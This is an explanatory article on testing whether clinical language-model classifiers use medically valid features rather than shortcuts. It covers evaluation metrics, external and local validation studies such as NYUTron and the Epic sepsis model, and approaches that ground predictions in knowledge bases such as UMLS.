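# Checking that clinical language-model classifiers reason from medically valid features

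## Clinical text classifiers and medically valid features

A clinical text classifier is a language model that reads a note from a patient's record and assigns it a category or a risk score. Doctors and nurses write these notes as free text, including admission notes, progress notes, and discharge summaries. The notes often include information missing from the coded parts of the record, such as how well a patient gets around or how bad the symptoms are.

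Some classifiers use a discharge summary to predict the chance that a patient will die within 30 or 90 days, or will be back in hospital within a month. Others extract information from a note, such as the diagnosis codes that fit it. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (Sakib, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied an extraction task in which the model decides from a patient's social history whether drug use is current, past or absent. In extraction tasks, the answer is usually in the text. According to *CLSGen* (2026), a discharge summary contains no direct signal of whether the patient will survive the following weeks, so a predictive model has to rely on indirect signs, some of which have nothing to do with the illness.

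Much of the research on clinical text classifiers uses MIMIC, a public database of de-identified records from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### Two ways to build a classifier

One way to build a clinical text classifier is to take a compact encoder, a network that turns text into numbers but does not write any, and adapt it to the task. In *ClinicalBERT*, Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2019) started from BERT, a general-purpose encoder, and trained it further on MIMIC notes with two tasks that need no labels: predicting hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. They then fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on examples with known outcomes, in this case past patients' notes labeled with whether each patient was readmitted within 30 days. A final layer converted h, the network's numerical summary of the text, into a probability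 of readmission, σ(Wh), where W is a set of learned weights and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

ClinicalBERT accepts only 512 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time. Huang and colleagues therefore cut long records into n pieces, scored each piece, and combined the scores into a predicted readmission risk, (P_max + P_mean × n/2) / (1 + n/2), where P_max is the highest score and P_mean the average. If one piece out of ten scores 0.8 and the rest score zero, the patient's predicted risk is 0.2. The formula includes the highest score because many passages have no bearing on readmission, and it includes the average so that a single unusual passage doesn't determine the result.

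The other way is to give a general language model the note and a plain-language instruction, with no task-specific training. In the mortality task of *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical text tasks, the model must answer only "Yes" or "No", without explanation, when asked whether the patient will die during the current admission. To get a risk score, researchers use the probability that the model assigns to each permitted answer. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to predict death within 90 days of discharge among cancer patients. A prompt can also include a few past patients with their outcomes, which is called few-shot prompting.

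### Scoring a classifier when few patients die

Deaths soon after discharge are rare. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) uses a benchmark in which about 1,830 of 49,832 notes, just under 4%, preceded a death within 30 days. This rarity makes some familiar measures misleading.

If 40 of 1,000 discharged patients die, a program that predicts survival for everybody is right 96% of the time but useless, because it identifies none of the deaths. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of these patients as high-risk, and 22 of them die, along with 18 of the 900 it did not flag. Its precision is the share of flagged patients who die, 22%. Its recall is the share of all deaths that it flagged, 22 out of 40, or 55%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is a common summary of the two, and here it is 0.31. The classifier's accuracy is 90.4%, lower than that of the program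 that always predicts survival.

Precision and recall depend on the threshold for flagging a patient, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The example has 40 × 960 = 38,400 such pairs. If the classifier gives all flagged patients one score and everyone else a lower one, it ranks 19,404 pairs correctly (22 flagged deaths × 882 unflagged survivors) and ties on 17,592. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 28,200 / 38,400, or 0.73.

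AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks patients, not whether its probabilities are accurate. Suppose the classifier gives flagged patients a risk of 22% and the others 2%. These predictions are calibrated, meaning they match how often patients die. If the classifier instead gave them 60% and 20%, the order of the patients and the AUROC would stay the same, but the predicted number of deaths would rise from 40 to 240. The Brier score captures this error because it averages the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). Lower scores are better. The calibrated predictions score 0.035 and the inflated ones 0.078, which is worse than the 0.038 from giving every patient a 4% risk.

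With real patients, a model can also do well on one measure and poorly on another. When Zhan and colleagues added five similar past patients to their prompt, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.8% and the Brier score improved from 0.227 to 0.144, but AUROC fell by 0.034. The model was predicting death less often (for 18% of patients instead of 36%, in a group where 16% died), not getting better at telling who would die. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, found the opposite problem in a model that reads records converted into structured text. It ranked patients very well by risk of death in hospital (AUROC 0.926), but its predicted risks differed from the observed rates by 29 percentage points on average. Adjusting the probabilities using 50 to 200 local patients cut that error to under one point without changing the ranking.

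Neither prompting a model nor training one on labelled data is consistently better. In Zhan and colleagues' test, the bare prompt did about as well as classifiers trained on labelled summaries, although rewording the instruction changed the mean AUROC from 0.828 to 0.858. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) looked for stigmatizing or flattering descriptions of patients. Their best result came from a fine-tuned encoder, which reached an F1 of 0.96 on delivery notes from Mount Sinai in New York but below 0.70 on discharge summaries from Boston.

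No one could have predicted that fall from the New York score. A cue that happens to work in the training notes will usually also work in test notes from the same wards, so using it will improve the classifier's score on every measure above.

### Three conditions for a valid feature

A medically valid feature is information in the record that is clinically relevant (it bears on the patient's condition), available when the model makes its prediction, and stable (it keeps its meaning across hospitals and authors). A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails at least one of these conditions.

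A feature needs more than medical relevance, for reasons that Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) set out in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*. Information from after the moment of prediction can reveal the answer in testing, but it does not exist yet in real use. Careful researchers therefore rebuild the record as it stood at the time. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), the model receives only what staff had documented up to the prediction time, and Lee and colleagues withheld diagnoses stamped at discharge from predictions made 24 hours after admission. Features can also be unstable across sites, because hospitals order different tests, report them in different units and under different codes, and write notes differently. Landi and colleagues also found that some terms with a clinical meaning in one specialty carry a judgement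 of the patient in another.

Lasko and colleagues would not accept a strict version of the relevance condition. They point out that a radiologist wants to know who ordered a film and why, and they see no reason a model shouldn't use the same hints.

An invented discharge note shows how the conditions distinguish one line from another. The task is to estimate, at discharge, the patient's risk of dying within 30 days.

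*"78-year-old woman with heart failure. Creatinine 2.9 mg/dL today, 1.4 on admission."* The doubling of her creatinine is a valid feature because creatinine builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, and the result is in the record before she goes home. Kidney failure is also the same condition in every hospital, though a model that has only seen milligrams per decilitre may misinterpret results reported in other units.

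The line *"Mercy General Hospital, Ward 7 West"* is a site cue. Suppose the training data mix notes from Mercy, which takes the region's sickest heart patients, with notes from a quieter hospital nearby. The hospital's name alone then predicts death, and a model can raise every Mercy patient's score without using the rest of the note. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) calls this confounding by provenance: the model associates signs of a note's source with how common the label is in that source. The line fails on relevance because this woman would be just as ill in another building. It also fails on stability because a third hospital may have no Ward 7 West, or may use that ward for hip-replacement patients.

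The line "GOALS OF CARE: discussed" is a style cue, though it looks clinical. At Mercy, it is a strong warning because doctors add the heading only when they fear that a patient may die soon. At another hospital, it is boilerplate that the software prints in every note. The line fails on stability because its meaning changes between hospitals.

The note *"Addendum, four days after discharge: daughter telephoned, patient now in home hospice"* contains a timing cue. The cue is highly relevant and means much the same everywhere, but it fails on availability because nobody could have known it on the day of discharge. It may be the hardest of the three shortcuts to catch by reading, since any doctor who saw the model relying on it would agree that hospice patients are likely to die.

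### The asthma case

The best-known example of a misleading feature in this field predates language models. In the mid-1990s, a project at several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks performed best, on one dataset by a wide margin (an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of features). Another system in the project produced readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of death.

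*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explained where the rule came from. Asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The pattern in the data was real, but a hospital that followed it would endanger asthmatics by sending them home without the intensive care that had been keeping them alive.

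The project chose logistic regression over neural networks, and anyone could find the weight on asthma in the regression and change it. The researchers knew ways to repair the asthma problem in a neural network, but they worried that they could not see what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues found other such patterns when they trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 of the pneumonia patients, 10.86% of whom had died. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected the same explanation, that these patients received earlier and more aggressive care. A missing blood urea result also lowered the risk, probably because doctors do not order the test for patients who look healthy.

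Asthma is clinically relevant and known to doctors at admission, but its link with survival is not stable, because it held only while asthmatics received intensive care. Lasko and colleagues instead attribute the problem to a mismatch: the model soundly estimated how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, while its users wanted to know about survival at home. In their view, changing the asthma weight by hand corrects only one effect of that mismatch. They seem right about the cause, but even this correction was possible only because somebody could read the model.

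### What a model encodes and what it uses

The researchers of the 1990s were certain that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern, because the rule-based system had. Testing such an assumption in a language model requires distinguishing information the model encodes from information it uses. A model encodes information if somebody can recover it from the model's internal activity, and uses that information if its output would change without it.

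The standard tool for finding what a model encodes is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the model's internal activity. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, showed that a probe's success is little evidence that the model uses the property. They trained a probe on BERT's activity, deleted the direction the probe had relied on, trained another, and repeated this until no probe could beat a constant guess. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet deleting that information left word prediction at 94%. Deleting the part of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered it from 94% to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by only about four points. So BERT encoded both properties,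 but at that stage of its processing, of the two, it used only the part of speech. The method assumes that one can remove a single property cleanly, but correlated properties may be removed with it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) could predict the strength of the evidence behind a medical claim, imperfectly, from the internal activity of all 22 language models he tested. When he asked the models to state it, their answers were no better than chance. Much of the signal came from the wording of the claims. A classifier may likewise encode a shortcut without using it. If a probe can identify which hospital a note came from, the classifier encodes that information, but the probe doesn't show whether it affects the risk score.

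Showing that a classifier uses a feature requires an intervention. In social histories with no drug use, Sakib and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrongly reported drug use in 66% of notes that recorded drinking and 29% of notes that did not. This is only a correlation, since notes about drinkers may differ in many other ways. When they deleted the mentions of alcohol, the error rate fell from 66% to 55%, which shows that the model was using those mentions. But the deletion removed only 11 points of the 37-point gap, so most of the difference must come from something else in the notes.

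There are three competing views on how to ensure that a classifier relies on valid features. Supporters of external validation would test the finished model on patients from hospitals or time periods not used to build it, and would take stable ranking and calibration there as proof. Supporters of knowledge bases, which are curated stores of medical concepts and relations, would tie the model's inputs, internal features or outputs to entries in them, and would accept a traceable link from each prediction to established medical knowledge as proof. Supporters of feature constraints would stop the model from using specified shortcuts, and would take it as proof if a prediction stays the same when the shortcut changes but the clinical facts do not.

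## The case for testing on other hospitals' records

The case for external validation starts from medicine's practice of judging treatments by their results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of prescribing lithium, they still haven't settled how it steadies mood. They kept using both because patients got better. Treatments with a convincing rationale have often done worse. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing more tissue would leave less cancer to return, but a series of clinical trials showed that they were wrong. High doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A seemed a sensible way to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but a trial was stopped early because the people taking them got more cancer and died more often.

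Supporters say that results can justify using a classifier, just as they can justify using a drug. Doctors also rely on associations they cannot fully explain when they judge how a trial result applies to a patient much older and sicker than anyone in the trial. If a hospital insists on an interpretable model and gets a less accurate one, it will miss patients whom the more accurate model would have caught.

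Advocates of testing on other hospitals' records agree with Lasko and colleagues that the model in the asthma case predicted something other than what its users wanted to know. They therefore recommend stating exactly which decision a model is for, testing it on that decision, and forbidding other uses. This is sound advice, but testing at a second hospital that also sent its asthmatics straight to intensive care would have confirmed the misleading rule.

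Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, add a practical argument. They think current explanation methods are unlikely to build trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias, as people hope, when the decisions are about individual patients. They would put the effort into rigorous validation instead. Unlike the argument from aspirin, theirs depends on how good explanation methods are, so it could weaken as the methods improve.

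"Validation" can mean anything from a quick check to a randomized trial. In the simplest form, researchers test the model on held-out patients from the same records. They then test it on patients from a later period, and after that on patients from another hospital. The next step is silent running, in which the model scores live patients but nobody acts on the scores. The most demanding step is a prospective trial, which compares patients treated with and without the model's help.

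### Held-out patients and later patients

A held-out test detects whether a model has memorized its training notes, but only if each patient's notes all fall on one side of the split. Otherwise, the model may recognize patients from its training data. The test can't detect a problem that affects all the records, such as a template every ward uses or an outcome that leaks into every note.

Testing on a random split can overstate a model's performance. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained NYUTron, an encoder, on 7.25 million notes from the four hospitals of NYU Langone Health in New York and fine-tuned it to predict readmission within 30 days. Its AUROC was 0.841 on a random sample of notes from the training period, but 0.802 on notes from the following months, June to December 2021.

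The same paper compared NYUTron with six physicians on 20 discharge summaries. The model identified 9 of the 11 readmissions and the median physician identified half, with the same rate of false alarms. But the sample was very small and came from the random split, which Jiang and colleagues say does not resemble real use.

Testing on a later period catches changes in patients, treatments and paperwork. *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (2024) reports results for ClinicLLM, a model that predicts readmission from admission notes at four hospitals in one system. Its overall AUROC fell from 0.769 on a random split to 0.736 on later notes. The drop was much larger at the smallest hospital, from 0.709 to 0.512, which is close to guessing. These drops occurred even though all four hospitals had supplied training notes, so this was not a test on outside hospitals.

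The table compares how the jointly trained model and versions trained only on each hospital's own notes performed on later notes. The calibration gap is the average difference between predicted and observed risk.

| Hospital | Own training notes | AUROC, joint training | AUROC, local training | Calibration gap, joint | Calibration gap, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
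| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The model could guess hidden words in Hospital 4's notes about as well as in notes from the other three hospitals, so unfamiliar wording does not seem to explain its failure there. Having few training notes probably hurt its performance, but the number of notes can't fully explain why hospitals differ, because the model did better at Hospital 1 than at Hospital 2 even when given equal numbers of notes from each.

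The researchers also tried to help the two small hospitals by adding training notes from similar patients at the larger ones. At Hospital 4, this raised the AUROC on the random split from 0.709 to 0.748 but lowered it on later notes from 0.512 to 0.500. A team that tested only on the random split would have adopted the change, even though it made the model slightly worse in the conditions that matter.

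Breaking results down by patient group can also reveal poor performance. ClinicLLM's AUROC was 0.81 for patients aged 18 to 35 but 0.65 for those over 60. It was 0.58 for patients with the most severe combinations of chronic disease, a third of whom returned to the hospital within a month. Some of the overall score probably comes from telling old, sick patients from young, healthy ones, which doctors can already do without software.

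Records from a later period at the same hospital still reflect any practices the hospital hasn't changed. Mercy's ward names and its habit of writing "GOALS OF CARE" only for dying patients would be as useful to a classifier next year as they were last year.

### Other hospitals

Moving to another hospital changes the staff, software and patients all at once. If a classifier relies on a cue that exists only at the first hospital, its score should fall. Landi and colleagues used this test and found that their classifier of biased language, which scored well in New York, did poorly in Boston. Because so much changes between hospitals, the test alone can't identify why a score fell.

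The mildest version of the test uses other hospitals in the same health system. In *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2024) built CS-BERT, an encoder that reads surgeons' operative reports and fills in the procedure fields of a national heart-surgery registry. They trained it at the Cleveland Clinic's main campus and ran it without adjustment at two satellite hospitals. Its F1 was 0.886 at the main campus, 0.887 at Hillcrest and 0.924 at Fairview.

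That is a good result, and the hospitals did differ. Some surgeons work only at the satellites, and coronary bypass made up 47% of operations at Hillcrest against 35% at the main campus. But several things made the test easier. The comparison covered only common procedures, and on rare ones the model's F1 was about 0.30 even at the hospital where it was trained. The task is extraction, so the answer is usually in the report. The team had also removed names, addresses and automatic headings before training. These were some of the most obvious clues to which hospital a report came from, so the result may be partly due to the third camp's method of controlling the model's input.

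CS-BERT also performed well despite most changes over time. When the researchers trained it without the newest version of the registry and then tested it on that version, the F1 was again 0.886. The model performed noticeably worse on the oldest version, which they attributed to real changes in surgery and record-keeping, including the arrival of valve replacement through a catheter in 2014.

Deng, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier across a much greater distance, from Switzerland to the United States, in *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on records from a sleep clinic in Bern to identify which of six conditions a patient has, including diabetes, high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation. Its F1 averaged over the six conditions was 0.92 on 250 Bern records and, with no further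 training, 0.88 on 250 American discharge summaries from MIMIC.

The model lost only four F1 points when it was moved from German to English and from sleep medicine to intensive care, but the labels were also made differently. In Bern, two doctors read every record and a third settled disagreements. In the American test, the labels came from diagnosis codes. Most of the drop was in recall, which would fall through no fault of the model if coders had recorded conditions that the summary never mentions. Recall might also have fallen because Bern's doctors often list risk factors together in one section and the model had learned to rely on that layout, as Deng and colleagues suspect. The two F1 scores alone can't separate these explanations.

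Prediction seems to need more local training data than extraction. Jiang and colleagues pretrained three versions of NYUTron, using notes from a Manhattan hospital, a Brooklyn hospital or all four hospitals. They fine-tuned each version on readmissions from either Manhattan or Brooklyn, and tested the results at both. Regardless of pretraining, versions fine-tuned on the test hospital's readmissions did better than those fine-tuned on the other hospital's. The source of the pretraining notes mattered less. A model pretrained on clinical text from the University of Florida matched NYUTron (0.801 against 0.799) when fine-tuned on the full set of New York readmission examples. A model can therefore learn clinical language from almost any hospital's notes, but the link between a note and a readmission seems to depend partly on the hospital.

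Many published models that don't use text fail this step. *External validation of 87 clinical prediction models supporting clinical decisions* tested breast cancer models on a national registry and found that only 34 of the 87 (39%) both ranked patients well and gave accurate probabilities. Forty-one reached an AUROC of 0.7, which measures ranking alone.

### Silent running and trials

Silent running keeps late information out of the model's inputs, because a live system can read only what already exists. A model that scored the invented note on the day of discharge could not have read the hospice addendum. Silent running also reveals mundane but serious faults, such as a data feed that arrives late.

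From January to April 2022, NYUTron ran on discharge notes at NYU Langone as physicians signed them, without affecting anyone's care. Its AUROC over 29,286 discharges was 0.787, a little below the 0.802 from the later-period test. It flagged 2,692 of the 3,271 readmissions, or 82%, and 20.6% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply about 13,100 flags, or 45% of discharges.

Six physicians then reviewed 100 of the readmissions that the model had correctly predicted and judged 27 preventable. If that share holds for the rest, about one flag in 18 identified a preventable readmission. Whether that justifies phoning nearly half of all discharged patients depends on staffing and money, which the AUROC doesn't measure.

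Silent running also doesn't show what doctors will do with a score. Jiang and colleagues say the "ultimate validation" for that must be randomized trials of specific interventions, such as not discharging high-risk patients early. Of the validation steps, only a trial measures whether patients do better. It tests the model together with the staff's response to it, so a good model can fail because staff don't have time to act on its scores. A successful trial still doesn't show which features the model used, and the result may not carry over to another hospital or a later version of the software.

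The lower steps are also harder to repeat once a model is in use. If a readmission model works, the patients it flags get extra care and fewer of them return, so its correct warnings start to look like false alarms. Hospitals therefore have good reason to do silent testing before anyone sees the scores.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known outside test of a hospital prediction tool was of a form of logistic regression, not a language model. Epic Systems, a large vendor of hospital record software, released the tool in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

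*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations, and about one in eight alerts was correct. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). It caught only 183 cases that doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

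Epic and the University of Michigan team tested the model against different definitions of sepsis, so the gap between their results doesn't simply show that the model failed at new hospitals. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores that came after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins.

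So the change of definition may have mattered as much as the change of hospital. If the Michigan team had used Epic's labels as well as its model, it might well have got Epic's numbers. An outside test is only as independent as its labels, and this is also true when researchers check a text classifier against another hospital's billing codes.

Tests at other hospitals also produced varying results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports published AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version, from slightly worse than chance to good. Some of the variation was linked to differences in patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the tool did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

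### Validating again, hospital by hospital

Because of results like these, some of the strongest advocates of validation distrust the word "validated". Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) object to it in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. A good score shows how a model performed on one hospital's patients over one period. Patients, treatments and record systems keep changing, and good scores in any number of past tests don't guarantee a good score at the next hospital.

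The usual reply is to propose recurring local validation, in which every hospital tests the model on its own patients before switching it on and keeps testing it afterwards. Epic's second sepsis model, released in 2022, shows why this is attractive. It trains on each hospital's own records, whereas the first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes.

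In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. It outperformed the old version at all four, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught far less than 60% of its cases. Even at locally chosen thresholds, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

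All four systems had fine-tuned the model before using it, so Wong and colleagues were in effect testing four related models and could not say how the model performs without local training. They advise each hospital to check its own copy.

Local testing can miss shortcuts, a drawback its supporters tend to overlook. A hospital that trains a model on its own notes and tests it on its own later notes is back at the second step of the ladder. Its ward names and headings still mean what they meant in training, so a model that relies on them will pass. Supporters can reply that a shortcut does no harm while it works, and that frequent testing will show when it stops working. That is reasonable if the tests are frequent and large enough to detect the change.

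Small hospitals will struggle to collect enough records for these tests. In the earlier example of 1,000 discharges and 40 deaths, a measured AUROC of 0.80 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.88 by the usual formula, so a real decline to 0.75 could easily go unnoticed. Narrowing the margin to 0.03 either way would take roughly 7,700 discharges. A hospital that discharges 3,000 patients a year would need two and a half years to collect them, and by then the staff may have changed their templates or the vendor may have changed the model.

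Fixing a model's calibration takes fewer resources than retraining a model that ranks patients badly. The MedJev study needed only 50 to 200 local patients to fix calibration. Each fine-tuning run of NYUTron took eight high-end graphics processors six hours, which a university hospital can afford but many others cannot. The CS-BERT researchers say that most surgical sites have neither the computing power nor the number of operations to keep retraining a model. Someone also has to supply correct labels, and in Bern two experienced doctors read 250 records to do this.

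Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version of its sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

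## The case for tying predictions to medical knowledge bases

Repeated local testing can show that a hospital's classifier has stopped working, but not which features it relied on. Supporters of knowledge bases think medicine already has what it needs to identify them. For more than a century, doctors and librarians have compiled lists of diseases, symptoms, drugs and body parts, and more recently of how these relate to one another. If a classifier has to use those lists to reach a prediction, a doctor can check the prediction as she would check a colleague's reasoning, by asking which finding pointed to which disease.

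In the invented discharge note, the rise in creatinine links to kidney failure, but "Ward 7 West" links to no medical concept, so a system that accepted only linked evidence would ignore the ward name. The asthma rule would also have been easier to catch if the neural network had been required to list asthma as its evidence.

Knowledge bases are also easier to maintain because they consist of separate entries that people can read and correct. Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* that the medical knowledge a language model picks up in training is hard to inspect and costly to update.

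### ICD-10, SNOMED CT and UMLS

ICD-10 is the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. It sorts conditions into chapters, mostly by body system or cause, and gives each one a code, such as N17.9 for unspecified acute kidney failure and I50.9 for unspecified heart failure. Governments use the codes to count illnesses and deaths, and American hospitals use a more detailed version, ICD-10-CM, to bill for care. The classification is a tree, so it shows that one condition is a kind of another but little else about how they relate.

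SNOMED CT is a vocabulary for recording the care of individual patients. Its more than 350,000 concepts cover diseases, symptoms, test findings, procedures and organisms, and each concept has synonyms. It also defines concepts by their relations to other concepts. Viral pneumonia, for example, is a kind of pneumonia located in the lung and caused by a virus.

UMLS, the Unified Medical Language System, combines these vocabularies with many others. The US National Library of Medicine first released it in 1990 and updates it twice a year. According to Zeng and colleagues, the second release of 2025 combined 190 vocabularies into 3.49 million concepts with 17.39 million names. Each concept has an identifier, so "lungs" and "pulmonary" both map to C0024109. Each concept also has at least one of about 130 semantic types, such as "Disease or Syndrome". Researchers usually turn UMLS into a knowledge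 graph, a network with concepts as nodes and the relations between them as edges.

None of the three knowledge bases gives the chance that a woman with heart failure and failing kidneys will die within a month. They mostly describe medical concepts and the relationships between them, so a classifier that predicts death still has to learn the risks from data on past patients.

### Concept knowledge in the encoder

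The earliest place to add medical knowledge is the encoder's training. In *UmlsBERT*, Michalopoulos, Wang and colleagues (2020) took Bio_ClinicalBERT, an encoder already trained on hospital notes, and trained it further on MIMIC notes with two changes. First, they added a vector for the semantic type to the input for each medical word, so the input for "heart" also indicated that it is a body part. Second, when the encoder had to predict a hidden word, they also counted words that share its UMLS concept as correct, such as "lung" and "pulmonary" for "lungs".

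UmlsBERT learned some useful synonyms. Its nearest neighbors included "pedal" for "feet" and "ren", from the Latin, for "kidney". On MedNLI, a test of whether one clinical sentence follows from another, its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 81.2% for Bio_ClinicalBERT. On two tests of finding medical concepts in notes, its F1 was higher by 0.009 and 0.005.

The improvement is hard to attribute entirely to UMLS. UmlsBERT had a million more training steps on hospital notes than Bio_ClinicalBERT, the model it started from, and Michalopoulos and colleagues did not give Bio_ClinicalBERT the same extra training without UMLS. BioBERT, which was trained on medical papers with neither UMLS nor hospital notes, scored 82.2% on MedNLI. When the researchers removed only the semantic types from UmlsBERT, its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 82.3%, so they probably helped a little.

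Learning synonyms should make a classifier less sensitive to a finding's wording. But UmlsBERT still processes words without a UMLS concept as ordinary BERT does, so the encoder can rely on a ward's name as much as before.

### Relations retrieved for each patient

A second group of methods looks up relations for each patient. *GraphCare* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) uses the coded diagnoses, procedures and drugs in MIMIC, not the notes. For each code, it takes the neighboring concepts in UMLS and prompts GPT-4 for further relations, such as "tuberculosis, affects, lungs". It merges near-duplicates, combines the relations into one graph per patient, and trains a graph neural network on these graphs, in which each node repeatedly updates its numbers using those of its neighbors.

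GraphCare predicted whether a patient would die during the next hospital visit with an AUROC of 0.703 on the older version of MIMIC, compared with 0.615 for the best competing model. The competing models differed from GraphCare in many ways besides the graph. A closer comparison varied the share of outside knowledge given to GraphCare from 0% to 100%. Performance rose with the share, although relations from GPT-4 helped more than those from UMLS for predicting death.

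The researchers also presented a patient whose death only GraphCare had predicted, with "deadly cancer" among the most important nodes. That node's importance may not show sound reasoning, because they had set the network's starting weights by how closely each node's name resembled a phrase such as "terminal condition". "Deadly cancer" would have started with a high weight before the network had seen any patients.

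The same group's next system, KARE, passes the knowledge to a language model as text. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Healthcare Predictions with Knowledge Graph Community Retrieval*, built a graph from UMLS, medical abstracts and a language model's suggestions. They divided it into clusters of related concepts, had a language model summarize each cluster, and added the most relevant summaries to the patient's coded record. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to write out its reasoning and predict the outcome.

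KARE offers a cleaner comparison because the researchers trained the same model with and without the retrieved summaries. With the summaries, accuracy on readmission within 15 days rose from 64.7% to 72.2% on the newer MIMIC data. On the older data, the share of deaths that the model correctly predicted rose from 15.8% to 24.7%, or roughly five more of the about 54 deaths in the test set. But in the readmission test, removing the curated UMLS relations reduced performance the least, and removing the language model's own suggestions reduced it the most. The written reasoning is also weak evidence, since Mistral learned it from examples that another language model wrote after seeing each patient's true outcome.

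*Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DR.KNOWS, a system designed to help a language model list a patient's current diagnoses from a daily progress note. A program first finds the UMLS concepts in the note, such as fever, cough and sepsis. DR.KNOWS then scores each concept's neighbors in the knowledge graph by their relevance to the note, keeps the best few, and repeats the search one step further out. To keep the search manageable, a physician had cut the 270 types of relation to the 107 most useful for diagnosis. The language model receives the resulting paths as text, with arrows between concepts.

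Adding the paths raised F1 on the diagnoses from 0.262 to 0.278 for a fine-tuned T5 model, and from 0.210 to 0.260 for GPT-3.5 with five worked examples in the prompt. With no examples, GPT-3.5's F1 rose from 0.160 to 0.182, but its wording became less like the doctors'. Two medical professionals rated GPT-3.5's explanations for 92 notes and judged the reasoning correct in 55% of cases with the paths and 50% without.

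Those gains are real but modest, and the paths were often wrong. In the version of DR.KNOWS with the highest F1 on MIMIC notes, only 19% of the retrieved concepts matched a diagnosis the doctors listed. A doctor could trace each of the others through genuine medical relations to an unlisted diagnosis.

### Codes and citations on the output

The third option is to have the model justify its answer with codes, citations or steps from a guideline. *DiReCT* (2024) provides a knowledge graph for this purpose, which eight specialists built from diagnostic guidelines and their own experience. The graph for heart failure starts from "Suspected Heart Failure", with its risk factors, symptoms and signs, and leads to more specific diagnoses, each with the evidence it requires. A doctor can check a model's answer against those requirements one step at a time.

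This is the most convenient form of grounding for a reader and the weakest evidence about the model. A classifier could raise the woman's risk because of "Ward 7 West" and then attach N17.9, the code for kidney failure. The code would be correct, and the note would support it, but it would have played no part in the score. (Some researchers instead attach ICD-10 labels to features inside the model, in order to control them.)

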